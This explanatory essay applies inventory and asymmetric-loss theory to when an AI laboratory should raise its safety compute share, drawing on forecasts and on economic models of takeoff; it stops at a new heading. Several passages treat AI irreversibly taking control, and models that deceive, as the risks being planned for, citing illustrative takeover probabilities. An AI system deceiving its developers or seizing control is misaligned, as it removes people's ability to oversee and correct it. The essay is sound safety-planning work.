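# Setting calendar dates for safety effort under uncertain AI timelines

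## What does it mean to set a date for raising the safety share?

Setting a date for safety effort means deciding in advance that, from a stated month, an AI laboratory will put a larger share of its resources into making its models less likely to cause harm. For example, a laboratory might give 5 percent of its compute (the chips and running time used to train and operate its models) to safety research. Its leaders have agreed to raise this to 25 percent before the models become dangerous, and they must choose the month today. Forecasters can give them only odds on when the danger will come. The leaders need either a way to choose a month from those odds or a reason to put something other than a month in the plan.

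The safety share is the fraction of a laboratory's research labor and compute that goes to safety research, but people quote it on two different bases, all compute or research compute alone. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts from a laboratory that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, which makes models more able, 5 percent into safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm, and 45 percent into serving customers. The 5 percent figure is realistic, and it equals 9 percent of research compute. Raising it to 25 percent of all compute would bring it to 45 percent of research compute if the extra came from capability research, or 33 percent if it came from serving customers. A plan for a "25 percent" safety share is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the base and the source of the extra compute.

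The size of the safety share depends on the base it is measured against, as the one published figure of this kind shows. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that research, training and internal use took at least 66 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year. If that July week was typical, safety work took roughly 4 percent of all compute. The 6 percent estimate is rough. Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and Anthropic calls it conservative.

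The amount of compute given to safety research can also grow while its share stays fixed. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, which is about how fast Anthropic's spending on compute grew between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, a laboratory that kept its safety share at 5 percent would, after about fourteen months, be giving safety research as much compute as 25 percent would provide today.

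### Why a laboratory can schedule the share

When people did all the research, it was hard to increase safety work fivefold on a set date, because managers had to hire specialists or persuade capability researchers to change fields. Automated research labor, or research done by AI systems, is easier to redirect because its quantity depends largely on how much compute a laboratory gives to running those systems. A laboratory can use the same model to make training cheaper one week and to look for signs of deception in another model the next. Redirecting compute this way avoids the months of retraining that staff would need.

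In August 2026, OpenAI shifted compute between models within a week. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on Astra, a model it suspected of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the processors that researchers used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, enough to make up about 85 percent of the drop. None of that compute moved from capability research to safety research, so the episode is evidence that a company can reallocate compute quickly, but not that it would be willing to reallocate it to safety. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the share-offering document quoted by Tom's Hardware.

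All this matters because AI systems do a substantial share of the research, by the laboratories' own 2026 accounts. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organization also uses agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps without a prompt for each. In mid-August it was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the humans' working time.

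Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and either led or collaborated in more than 90 percent. None of the measured work reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

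eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. At Anthropic, Claude writes 80 percent of the code, and human review of that code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also acknowledges that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Compute is therefore the part of the safety share that a laboratory can raise on a set date. If it raises only compute, the new agents' output will wait for the same few reviewers,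 so hiring has to start well before the date in the plan.

### What the date is a date for

The arrival date is the unknown date at which a stated dangerous capability first exists. The capability must be stated because "before the models turn dangerous" is too vague to schedule against.

One candidate is fully automated coding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an "Automated Coder" milestone. Gan treats this milestone as the start of the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan reports median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this period. Two people who agree about every technical fact could therefore give arrival dates a year apart because one means the start of the takeoff period and the other means its end.

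Automated AI research is another candidate, but definitions of it differ. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but it describes a system working under human supervision. AL5 on Anthropic's scale requires the AI to find a problem, decide how to solve it, and then build, test and deploy the solution with no human involved. OpenAI could therefore fully meet its target well before any system reaches AL5.

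A third possibility is the critical cyber level, the top grade for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which grades the risks of the company's models. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might already have reached this level. A laboratory that had tied its plan to this capability might therefore already have been late by the autumn of 2026, while the same laboratory could still have had years left if it had chosen AL5. Both choices are reasonable, because safety work against stolen or misused hacking tools differs from safety work against AI systems that build their successors unsupervised. But the leaders have to say which danger the extra 20 points are meant to address.

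### Reading a forecast

Once the capability is defined, a forecaster can assign probabilities to its possible arrival dates, producing a forecast distribution. The example below is invented and simpler than any real one. Suppose a forecaster made it at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance that the capability arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end | Hazard: chance per month if it has not arrived yet |
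|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2027 | 10% | 10% | 1.7% |
| July–December 2027 | 15% | 25% | 3.0% |
| January–June 2028 | 25% | 50% | 6.5% |
| July–December 2028 | 15% | 65% | 5.8% |
| 2029 | 15% | 80% | 4.6% |
| 2030 | 10% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 2031 or later, or never | 10% | 100% | – |

The forecaster's median date for arrival is the end of June 2028, meaning she sees a 50% chance of arrival by then. She sees a 10% chance by the end of June 2027 (the 10th percentile) and a 90% chance by the end of 2030 (the 90th percentile). Because the 10th and 90th percentiles are three and a half years apart, a headline such as "experts expect it in mid-2028" is a poor basis for a plan.

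The last column gives the hazard, the chance per month that an event happens given that it has not happened yet (the table treats it as constant within each period). This is the chance the laboratory will face if it reaches a later month and nothing has happened. In this example, the chance of arrival during 2029, as seen from 2026, is only 15 percent. But a laboratory that reached January 2029 without the capability arriving would face a 4.6 percent chance in that month and in each month after it, far more than at the start of 2027. Any use of the word "hazard" needs to specify the event. Gan uses it for the monthly chance of a catastrophe, by which he means a permanent loss of human control over AI, rather than the arrival of a capability.

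Turning the forecast into a date also requires the preparation time, which is the number of months of raised safety effort that a laboratory needs before the capability arrives. Suppose it is nine months. If the laboratory counts back from the median arrival date, it will raise the safety share at the end of September 2027. It will then have started too late if the capability arrives before the end of June 2028, which the forecaster considers 50 percent likely. To cut the chance of being late to one in four, the laboratory has to raise the share by the end of March 2027. To cut it to one in ten, it would have had to do so by the end of September 2026, three months before the forecast was made.

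Preparation time is also uncertain, and it depends on how much the safety share rises. Gan assumes that half of what a laboratory learns about safety at its usual share needs no dedicated compute (for instance, what it learns from studying models already in use), and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. On that assumption, raising the share fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent, speeds up learning by only about 60 percent. Work that takes nine months at 25 percent would take between fourteen and fifteen months at 5 percent. Nobody has measured this relationship, and a different one would change the date.

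### Two ways to be wrong, and four kinds of policy

If the laboratory raises the safety share too early, it gives up capability progress or revenue, and perhaps its position against competitors, while the danger is still far off. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors customer demand exceeds its available compute, so a customer would have paid to use any chip moved to safety research. In the invented forecast, if the laboratory raised the share at the end of September 2027 and the arrival came at the end of 2030, it would have kept up the extra effort for thirty months beyond the nine it needed.

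If the safety share rises too late, the capability will exist before the safety work is done. In an essay on automating alignment research (research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend), Joe Carlsmith worries most about a world in which fast AI labor does the capability work while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. He also describes a failure that bears more directly on the date, in which a laboratory might have AI systems that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and still fail because it left too little time for the work or put too little compute, money and staff into it.

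While the forecast is this wide, any date risks being too early or too late. The best date depends on how much harm being a month early does compared with being a month late. A laboratory can also change the form of the commitment, and the laboratory with its 5 percent has four main forms to choose from.

Under a fixed date, such as "25 percent from 1 October 2027", the share rises on that day regardless of what anyone has observed by then. A gradual rise also follows the calendar but takes smaller steps, for example to 10 percent in January 2027 and then by 5 points every six months until the share reaches 25 percent in July 2028. Under a constant share, the laboratory adopts one level immediately, perhaps 15 percent, and keeps it. This removes the need to choose a date, but the laboratory still has to guess how much is enough.

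The remaining form is a trigger, under which the share rises when the laboratory observes a stated event or measures a stated level of capability. For example, the plan might say "25 percent once AI leads a tenth of our research". The laboratory doesn't have to forecast when this will happen, but somebody has to measure honestly and often enough, and the trigger has to come at least one preparation time before the danger. Measuring twice a year may be too seldom. Anthropic's own index rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so a laboratory that checked such an index in February and August would have found it below the one-tenth trigger the first time and far above it the second.

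Setting a date differs from setting a capability trigger only because the pace of progress is unknown. Gan tests rules under which a laboratory switches its shares once, when capability has covered a stated part of the distance from Automated Coder to the end of the takeoff period. In his main scenario that distance takes 18 months, and as long as capability research keeps its share, capability always reaches the 30 percent mark about twelve months in. Switching at 30 percent is then the same as switching in month twelve. If progress runs twice as fast as expected, a laboratory using the trigger switches earlier than one using the date.

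## How do the costs of acting early and acting late determine the best date?

A laboratory that counts back from the median forecast accepts an even chance of being too late. Counting back from the 25th percentile reduces that chance to one in four. The chance it should accept depends on the costs of being a month early and a month late. The formula below takes these costs as given and combines them with a forecast to give a date.

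### Deriving the rule

Let T be the date the capability arrives and s the date the safety share rises, both in months from today. If preparation takes P months, the laboratory is ready at s + P. If the capability arrives later than that, the laboratory is ready T − (s + P) months too early, and each month costs a. If the capability arrives sooner, the laboratory is ready (s + P) − T months too late, and each month costs b.

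Suppose the leaders consider postponing the rise by one month. If the capability arrives after the laboratory is ready, the postponement saves them a. If it arrives before, the postponement costs them another b. Write F(t) for the cumulative forecast distribution, the probability that the capability has arrived by month t. The leaders then save a with probability 1 − F(s + P) and lose b with probability F(s + P). Postponing pays as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected loss. Each postponement raises F(s + P), which shrinks the saving and increases the loss, so the best date is the one at which they are equal:

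a × [1 − F(s + P)] = b × F(s + P), which gives F(s + P) = a/(a + b).

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio, and F(s + P) is the chance that the capability arrives before the laboratory is ready. At the best date, these two are equal. If a month too late costs three times as much as a month too early, the critical ratio is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent, and the laboratory should count back from the 25th percentile. In the invented forecast from the end of 2026, the best date is the end of March 2027. If a month too late costs nine times as much, the critical ratio is 10 percent. The best date had then already passed when the forecast was made, so the best remaining choice is to raise the share at once.

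The best date depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both does not change it. The far end of the forecast also has no effect. If the forecaster moved the last 10 percent of her probability from the 2030s to the 2060s, the expected cost of every candidate date would rise by the same amount, so the best date would not change.

### Newspapers, forecasts and commuters

In operations research this is the newsvendor problem. A vendor has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. If he loses $3 on each unsold paper and forgoes $1 of profit on each sale he misses, he should set his stock so that there is a 25 percent chance of demand falling below it. The laboratory's calculation is the same, with months in place of papers.

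The modern treatment comes from Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951). *Optimal Inventory Policy* compares the cost of holding one more unit of stock with the expected benefit of having it. When the price per unit is constant and the damage grows in proportion to the shortage, the best stock leaves a chance of running out equal to the cost of one more unit divided by its value when somebody needs it. The introduction also covers nonprofit agencies and extends the idea of inventory to "disposable reserves of manpower" and stand-by devices, which is close to what a laboratory gets from early safety effort.

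Statisticians studying forecasting derived the same formula. Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a reprint of a 1969 paper, pointed out that in economics and management an error in one direction often costs more than an equal error in the other. He proposed adding a constant bias to the forecast before acting on it. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derived F = a/(a + b) for costs that rise linearly with the error in each direction. The formula works for a forecast of any shape. The best date is the one at which the cumulative probability reaches a/(a + b), which is the median only when a equals b.

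The problem most similar to the laboratory's is that of a traveler choosing when to leave for a trip of uncertain length, which Fosgerau and Karlström (2010) studied in *The value of reliability*. At the best departure time, her probability of arriving late is again the cost of a minute early divided by the sum of the costs of a minute early and a minute late. She knows her deadline but not her travel time, whereas the laboratory has an estimate of its preparation time, P, but doesn't know its deadline, T. The same formula applies to both because the costs depend only on the gap between being ready and being needed. A laboratory that is unsure of both T and P can apply the formula to the distribution of T − P, the latest date on which it could have started and still been ready.

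Fosgerau and Karlström also assume that the traveler learns nothing new by waiting, but a laboratory that waits learns something about how fast its models are improving. The formula therefore gives the best date for leaders who have to commit to a date today and will not revise it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve) with a mean of 36 months from now, and preparation takes 12 months. The table shows the month in which the share should rise for a narrower and a wider forecast.

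| Cost of a month too late, relative to a month too early | Critical ratio | Best month, standard deviation 9 | Best month, standard deviation 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 17.9 | 11.9 |
| 9 | 10% | 12.5 | 0.9 |

The 25th percentile of a normal distribution lies 0.674 standard deviations below its mean. With a standard deviation of 9 months, that is 6.1 months before the mean, so the laboratory should be ready by month 29.9 and should start 12 months earlier, at month 17.9.

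The median forecast is the best date only in the top row, where the two costs are equal, and there the width of the forecast makes no difference. In the bottom row, doubling the standard deviation moves the best date almost a year earlier, from month 12.5 to month 0.9, even though the median stays the same. Two leaders who both expect the capability in three years could therefore disagree about whether to act next month or in a year because one of them is less sure. Choosing the best date doesn't remove the risk of missing, and the remaining expected loss is larger when the forecast is wider.

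Estimating the cost ratio precisely has limited value, because the best date changes slowly as the ratio grows. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, tabulated how many standard deviations the best prediction lies from the mean at different cost ratios. The shift is 1.335 at a ratio of 10 and 2.334 at a ratio of 100. Someone who thinks lateness is a hundred times as bad as earliness should therefore act one standard deviation sooner than someone who thinks it is ten times as bad. That difference is 9 months in the narrower forecast and 18 in the wider one, which is significant but small for a tenfold disagreement about values.

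Uncertainty about the preparation time also moves the best date earlier. If P has a standard deviation of 4 months and is independent of the arrival date, the combined standard deviation increases from 9 to about 9.8 months. At a cost ratio of 9, this moves the best date for the rise from month 12.5 to month 11.4.

People find this adjustment hard to make. In experiments on the newsvendor problem, they tend to order amounts too close to average demand. Leaders who plan around the middle of a forecast would be making a similar mistake.

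### When each late month is worse than the one before

Straight-line costs treat the twelfth month of lateness as no worse than the first. That may be too mild if models keep improving while the safety work is unfinished. An alternative is the LINEX loss function, whose name joins "linear" and "exponential". Hal Varian introduced it in the 1970s for property-tax assessment, and Arnold Zellner developed it in 1986. Let x be the number of months by which the laboratory is late, with a negative x when it is early. The cost is then proportional to

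e^(kx) − kx − 1,

where k sets how quickly lateness gets worse. For large errors, the cost of being early grows almost in a straight line while the cost of being late grows exponentially. With k at 0.1 per month, being 6 months late costs about 1.5 times as much as being 6 months early. At 12 months the factor is 2.2, at 24 months it is 5.1 and at 36 months about 12. No single cost ratio describes such leaders, since the ratio depends on how large a miss they are thinking of.

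To find the best date, substitute s + P − T for x and take the average over the forecast. If T is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^(−kT) is e^(−kμ + k²σ²/2). Setting the derivative of the expected cost with respect to s to zero leaves

e^(k(s + P − μ) + k²σ²/2) = 1.

The exponent must therefore be zero, so s + P = μ − kσ²/2. Christoffersen and Diebold, like Cain and Janssen, obtained an adjustment of the same size, kσ²/2. It is subtracted here because an arrival earlier than the target does more harm than a later one.

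With k at 0.1 and a standard deviation of 9 months, the target is 4 months before the mean, so the rise belongs at about month 20. With a standard deviation of 18 months, the target is 16.2 months before the mean, and the rise belongs at month 7.8. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the shift, whereas under straight-line costs it only doubles the shift. Added uncertainty alone therefore moves the date earlier at an increasing rate.

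The LINEX date depends more heavily on the shape of the forecast than the straight-line date does. Christoffersen and Diebold note that their LINEX derivation needs a normal distribution, while the percentile rule does not. A normal forecast with a mean of 36 months and a standard deviation of 18 gives a 2.3 percent chance that the capability arrived before today, and the exponential term weights those impossible cases heavily. A gamma distribution starts at zero and has a long tail of late dates. Using one with the same mean and standard deviation moves the LINEX date from month 7.8 to month 13.7, but moves the straight-line date at a cost ratio of 9 only from month 0.9 to month 3.7. The LINEX formula is therefore good evidence about which way to shift the date, but a laboratory that wants a specific month from it has to know the early end of its forecast well.

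### Does a catastrophe have a monthly price?

A permanent loss of human control doesn't grow by the month, but the laboratory can still estimate a monthly cost of lateness from the added risk of catastrophe. Suppose that each month without finished safety work adds one percentage point to that risk, and that the leaders would accept 900 months' worth of the costs of acting early to prevent a certain catastrophe. A month of lateness then costs one percent of 900, or nine times as much as a month of earliness. Both numbers may be hard to defend, but people can at least argue about them.

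Being unready on the day the capability arrives might instead do all the harm at once. *Travel-Time Uncertainty, Departure Time Choice, and the Cost of the Morning Commute* (Noland and Small, 1995) adds a single penalty for arriving late at all, such as docked pay, to the usual costs per minute. Suppose this penalty, A, is the only cost of lateness. If the capability has not arrived by the time the laboratory would have been ready, postponing by a month saves the monthly cost a, but the laboratory loses A if the capability arrives during that month. It should therefore be ready when the monthly hazard of arrival reaches a/A.

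In the worked example with a standard deviation of 9, if being late is as bad as acting 100 months early, the best date for the rise is month 8.3. If being late is as bad as acting 1,000 months early, the best date is almost a month in the past. If it is as bad as acting 10 months early, the best date is month 25.4, which is later than the date found by counting back from the median. Calling the harm a catastrophe therefore does not justify an early date unless the leaders also believe the harm is large compared with what they give up by acting early.

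Noland and Small found that if a commuter's possible delay has an upper limit and the penalty for being late is high enough, the commuter will leave early enough to make lateness impossible. With uniformly distributed delays and steady traffic, this happens once arriving early by the full width of the delay range costs less than the penalty. The laboratory could do the same only if its forecast put no chance on the AI arriving before preparation could be finished, which excludes any forecast with some chance of arrival next month if preparation takes longer than that.

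Arrow and colleagues admitted that noncommercial organizations can only roughly estimate the penalty for running out of stock, and advised checking any estimate against the chance of running out that it implies. If demand is roughly normal and stock is measured in standard deviations, a penalty 10 times the cost of one more unit implies about a 5 percent chance of running out, and a penalty 100 times that cost implies about 0.3 percent. Leaders can check a date by working backwards from the chance of being late that they accept. A 50 percent chance implies that they consider a month late as bad as a month early. A 10 percent chance implies that they consider it 9 times as bad, and a 1 percent chance 99 times.

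Any date in the plan implies a price on catastrophe, even if the laboratory's leaders refuse to name one. If that price were infinite, the critical ratio would be zero, and the laboratory should act today under any forecast that allows arrival at any time. Anyone who schedules the rise in safety effort for next year therefore doesn't believe the price is infinite. Leaders who would rather not set a price can set a limit on risk instead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for example, sets a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe.

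### Costs with no common unit

A laboratory that is ready too early loses revenue and progress, but being ready too late may endanger other people. To use the formula, the laboratory's leaders need only a rate at which they would trade one for the other, not a common unit for both. They could ask whether they would accept being ready three months too early to avoid being ready one month too late, then six, then twelve. If their limit is nine months, the ratio is 9.

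Cain and Janssen did something like this with a real estate agent, asking him what he would expect to lose from a series of assumed pricing errors and fitting straight lines to his answers. Overestimating a selling price cost about 1.5 times as much as underestimating it by the same amount. The agent could learn from a market, but a laboratory's leaders have no equivalent for catastrophes, so their answers would be much less stable. They may be able to give only a range. In the worked example with the narrower forecast, a range of 3 to 9 still puts the date between months 12.5 and 17.9.

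A more serious difficulty is that the company loses the revenue when it acts early, while the public bears most of the harm when it acts late. Suppose a month of lateness does nine times as much damage as a month of earliness, but the company counts only a ninth of that damage because the rest falls on outsiders. It will then choose month 24.0 instead of the correct month 12.5, even though its arithmetic is right. Arrow and colleagues discuss a related problem inside large organizations, where a department cannot see how its decisions affect the whole. Their solution is for the head of the organization to set "intrinsic prices" that the department uses in its calculations. A government could try to do the same for a company through fines or liability, though it would first have to estimate the harm.

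### Worlds in which action matters more

So far we have assumed that being a month late does the same harm whether the capability arrives in 2027 or in 2045. Many people who work on AI risk doubt this. They argue for planning around early arrival even if it is unlikely, because fewer people would be prepared for it and the danger would be greater, so each bit of effort would achieve more.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges that argument. It is a rough research note from Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note distinguishes a timeline's probability from its leverage, which is the expected impact of a given strategy if that timeline proves correct. It compares timelines in which AI research and development becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

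Forethought accepts that AI takeover is probably more likely if automation comes early, and that fewer governments and philanthropists will have started working on the problem by then. But if automation comes later, people who care about the problem will have more time to raise money, train researchers and understand it. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. A later date would also probably mean slower progress after automation, which would leave more time to use AI systems of roughly human ability for safety work.

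The note's more original point is that preventing a takeover achieves less if the future then goes badly for another reason. The two authors each estimated the chance of a near-best future, given no takeover, by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people neither stop reflecting too soon nor fail to bargain with others. One author's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The greater risk of extreme concentration of power lowered the figures for 2027, and the greater influence of authoritarian states lowered those for 2045.

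On these figures, someone should favor the 2027 scenario over the 2035 one only if they could reduce takeover risk by 29 percent more in the 2027 scenario, or by 54 percent more on the second author's numbers. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet that condition, and that funders don't. A laboratory's safety share resembles both groups, because its researchers can start now, while its compute will buy more capable AI labor later.

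The authors acknowledge that their probabilities are guesses and that estimates made on a different day could have ranked 2027 first. The second author's figures are three to five times lower than the first's. This gap matters less than it seems for choosing a date, because the choice depends only on the relative leverage of the scenarios.

If leverage multiplies both costs, the laboratory can account for it by multiplying the forecast probability of each arrival date by the leverage at that date, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. The best date is still the one at which the cumulative probability reaches a/(a + b), but now under the reweighted distribution. The table starts from an invented forecast and applies Forethought's estimates, first with equal risk reduction in every scenario and then with twice as much in 2027.

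| Arrival | Forecast | Equal risk reduction, first author | Equal risk reduction, second author | Double in 2027, first author | Double in 2027, second author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 38% | 33% | 55% | 50% |
| 2035 | 40% | 49% | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| 2045 | 20% | 13% | 16% | 9% | 12% |

If being early is as bad as being late, the laboratory uses the median, and the weights can change the date. The median is 2035 in the forecast and in both columns with equal risk reduction. Doubling the effect in 2027 moves the median to 2027 on the first author's figures but is not quite enough to move it on the second author's. If being late is three times as bad as being early, the laboratory uses the 25th percentile, which is 2027 in every column. The debate about leverage therefore matters most to people who think being early and being late are about equally bad, because those who think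 being late is much worse will plan for early arrival anyway.

The reweighting is exact only when leverage multiplies both costs. But lost revenue is about the same in every scenario, so leverage may multiply only the cost of lateness. In the worked example with a standard deviation of 9 and a cost ratio of 3, if leverage is 50% higher for arrivals before month 36, the date moves from month 17.9 to month 16.7 when leverage multiplies both costs, and to month 15.8 when it multiplies only the cost of lateness. If leverage is instead higher for the later arrivals and multiplies both costs, the date moves to month 19.6. Tripling the cost ratio moves the date more than any of these changes.

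A laboratory that uses such weights should publish its forecast separately from the weighted version, because readers could otherwise take "we are planning for 2027" to mean "we expect it in 2027". It should also avoid counting the same consideration twice. If leaders set a high cost of lateness because early arrival would be especially dangerous, they have already included part of the leverage, and reweighting the forecast for the same reason would make the date too early.

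## What does raising the safety share too early cost?

A laboratory that raises its safety share too early has to take an extra 20 percentage points of its compute from other uses for every unnecessary month. The size of the loss and who bears it depend on where the compute comes from. Taking it from capability research delays better models, while taking it from customers reduces their service and the laboratory's revenue.

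### A model with two sources of compute

In his November 2026 model, Gan measures both sources in one unit, the value of the services that customers give up. Customers lose services directly when the laboratory moves their compute to safety research. When the compute comes from capability research instead, they wait longer for better models.

Gan takes his figures for the danger from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation. In the example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. If regulators enforced a limit on risk, the chance would fall to around 40 percent. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

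Gan assumed the remaining inputs, including a starting split of 50 percent research, 5 percent safety and 45 percent customers, and compute that doubles every six months. With the same compute, a model at the end of the takeoff period does research ten times as fast as one at the start. Gan also had to interpret the 40 percent, which he took to be the result of a twelve-month pause at the start of the period.

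All these inputs are judgments or assumptions, not estimates from data. Gan's papers are preprints, and he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, then checked the output himself. The model's catastrophe probabilities therefore deserve little weight as forecasts. The delays it calculates are more useful, because they don't depend on how dangerous AI is or how productive safety research is. They depend on the size of the cut, the growth of compute, the length of the takeoff period and how strongly research responds to compute.

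### How far a cut in research delays progress

In Gan's model, a laboratory that halves its capability research finishes in month 22.1 instead of month 18. There are two reasons the delay is 4.1 months rather than the 18 months it would be if halving the research doubled the time to finish.

The first is diminishing returns. Gan assumes that the pace of research is proportional to

(research share × total compute)^ε,

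where the elasticity ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. He sets it at one half, so halving the compute cuts the pace to 1/√2, or 71 percent, of what it was. If total compute never grew, the laboratory would take √2 times as long and finish 7.5 months late.

The rest of the difference comes from growing compute. Because the laboratory is running late, it does more of its work in months when it has more chips. Gan keeps track of this with what he calls a research clock, which counts accumulated research capacity instead of months. If compute doubles every six months and the elasticity is one half, research capacity doubles every twelve. At full speed, the laboratory has accumulated 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83 units, by month 18. A laboratory with a research share of x percent instead of 50 works at √(x/50) of the normal pace, so it finishes in the month t that satisfies

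2^(t/12) = 1 + 1.83/√(x/50).

When x is 25, the right side is 3.59 and t is 22.1. If the lab takes all 20 points for safety from capability research, x is 30 and t is 21.0, a delay of three months.

Small cuts to research cause less delay per percentage point than large ones. While research still has its full 50 percent, each percentage point taken from it for the whole takeoff period delays completion by about 0.11 months, or three and a half days. Gan uses this figure when he compares research and customers as sources for the safety share.

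The delay depends only moderately on how fast compute is assumed to grow. Doubling every six months means quadrupling every year, which is faster than OpenAI's recent or forecast growth. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the company's forecasts could imply about 2.5-fold growth a year to the end of 2027. At 2.5-fold growth, halving the research share would delay completion by 4.9 months instead of 4.1.

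The elasticity is harder to check. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess that researchers' labor would have to run about five times faster to double AI progress, and says the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. If progress follows a power of labor, those figures correspond to elasticities of about 0.43 and 0.33. This is only a rough check, because Gan's elasticity is for compute rather than labor. At an elasticity of one third, halving the research share loses 3.2 months. Even if research were fully proportional to compute, the loss would be only 5.4 months.

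Growing compute also lets a laboratory that starts late make the same progress with a smaller share of its compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan's companion paper, considers a laboratory that starts its capability research a year late, when its compute has quadrupled. It can then follow the original path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, reaching every milestone exactly twelve months late. It can use the three eighths this frees for safety or customers.

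This works only if the laboratory gets its compute regardless of what it earns. Gan assumes it does, which is reasonable over a short period. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. But by the same outlet's count, the company has also committed to roughly $800 billion of further capacity, which it will need revenue to pay for. A laboratory that gave up a large part of its sales for two years might therefore buy fewer chips, making the delay longer than the research clock implies.

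### When customers are the cheaper source

To compare the sources, Gan lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers at a constant rate, the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and customers keep 35.2 percent of compute. He then asks where one more percentage point should come from.

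If the laboratory moves one percentage point of its compute from customers to safety, customers lose the equivalent of about 1.3 percent of the takeoff period's services. Taking the point from capability research instead delays the end of the period, and the loss depends on what happens then. Once the period ends, the laboratory no longer needs capability research, which frees half its compute. If customers can use all of that compute at once, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent, and they lose about 2.1 percent because the jump comes later. If they can't use more than 45 percent, the delay mainly postpones better models, and they lose about 1.2 percent.

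Taking compute from research also delays each level of capability, so the laboratory has learned more about safety by the time it gets there. But it then spends longer at each dangerous level. At Gan's baseline, a point of compute taken from research cuts 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning, and a point taken from customers would cut more hazard.

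Gan compares two sources of extra safety compute by dividing the hazard removed by the services lost. Taking compute from customers removes more hazard per unit of services lost if customers can use all the freed compute, and taking it from capability research removes more if they can't use any. The better source changes when customers receive 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. Above that share, customers lose so much from a late finish that they do better to supply the extra safety compute themselves. Below it, capability research should supply some too.

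The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to Gan's main case | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on how much customers can use |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Elasticity of 0.3 | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Elasticity of 1 | 41.1% | Customers |
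| Three quarters of safety learning needs no compute (half in the main case) | 75.2% | Depends on how much customers can use |
| Safety research a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capability research |
| Takeoff period of 36 months | 60.9% | Depends on how much customers can use |

The delay caused by each percentage point depends on the research share and the elasticity. When research has 65 percent of the compute, losing one point slows it less, and the delay falls from 0.11 to 0.09 months. The service budget matters because customers lose more with each further point when they have less compute left.

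How one values service matters even more. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of the amount of service, so quadrupling a customer's service doubles its value. If he uses the fourth root instead, the threshold rises to 239.9 percent, and capability research is cheaper however much customers can use. He cites short-run demand estimates that suggest the value of extra service falls even faster, though customers may adapt more over longer periods.

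The 63.5 percent figure is therefore unsuitable for planning, but a laboratory that knows its own research share can still use the comparison.

### How laboratories divide their compute

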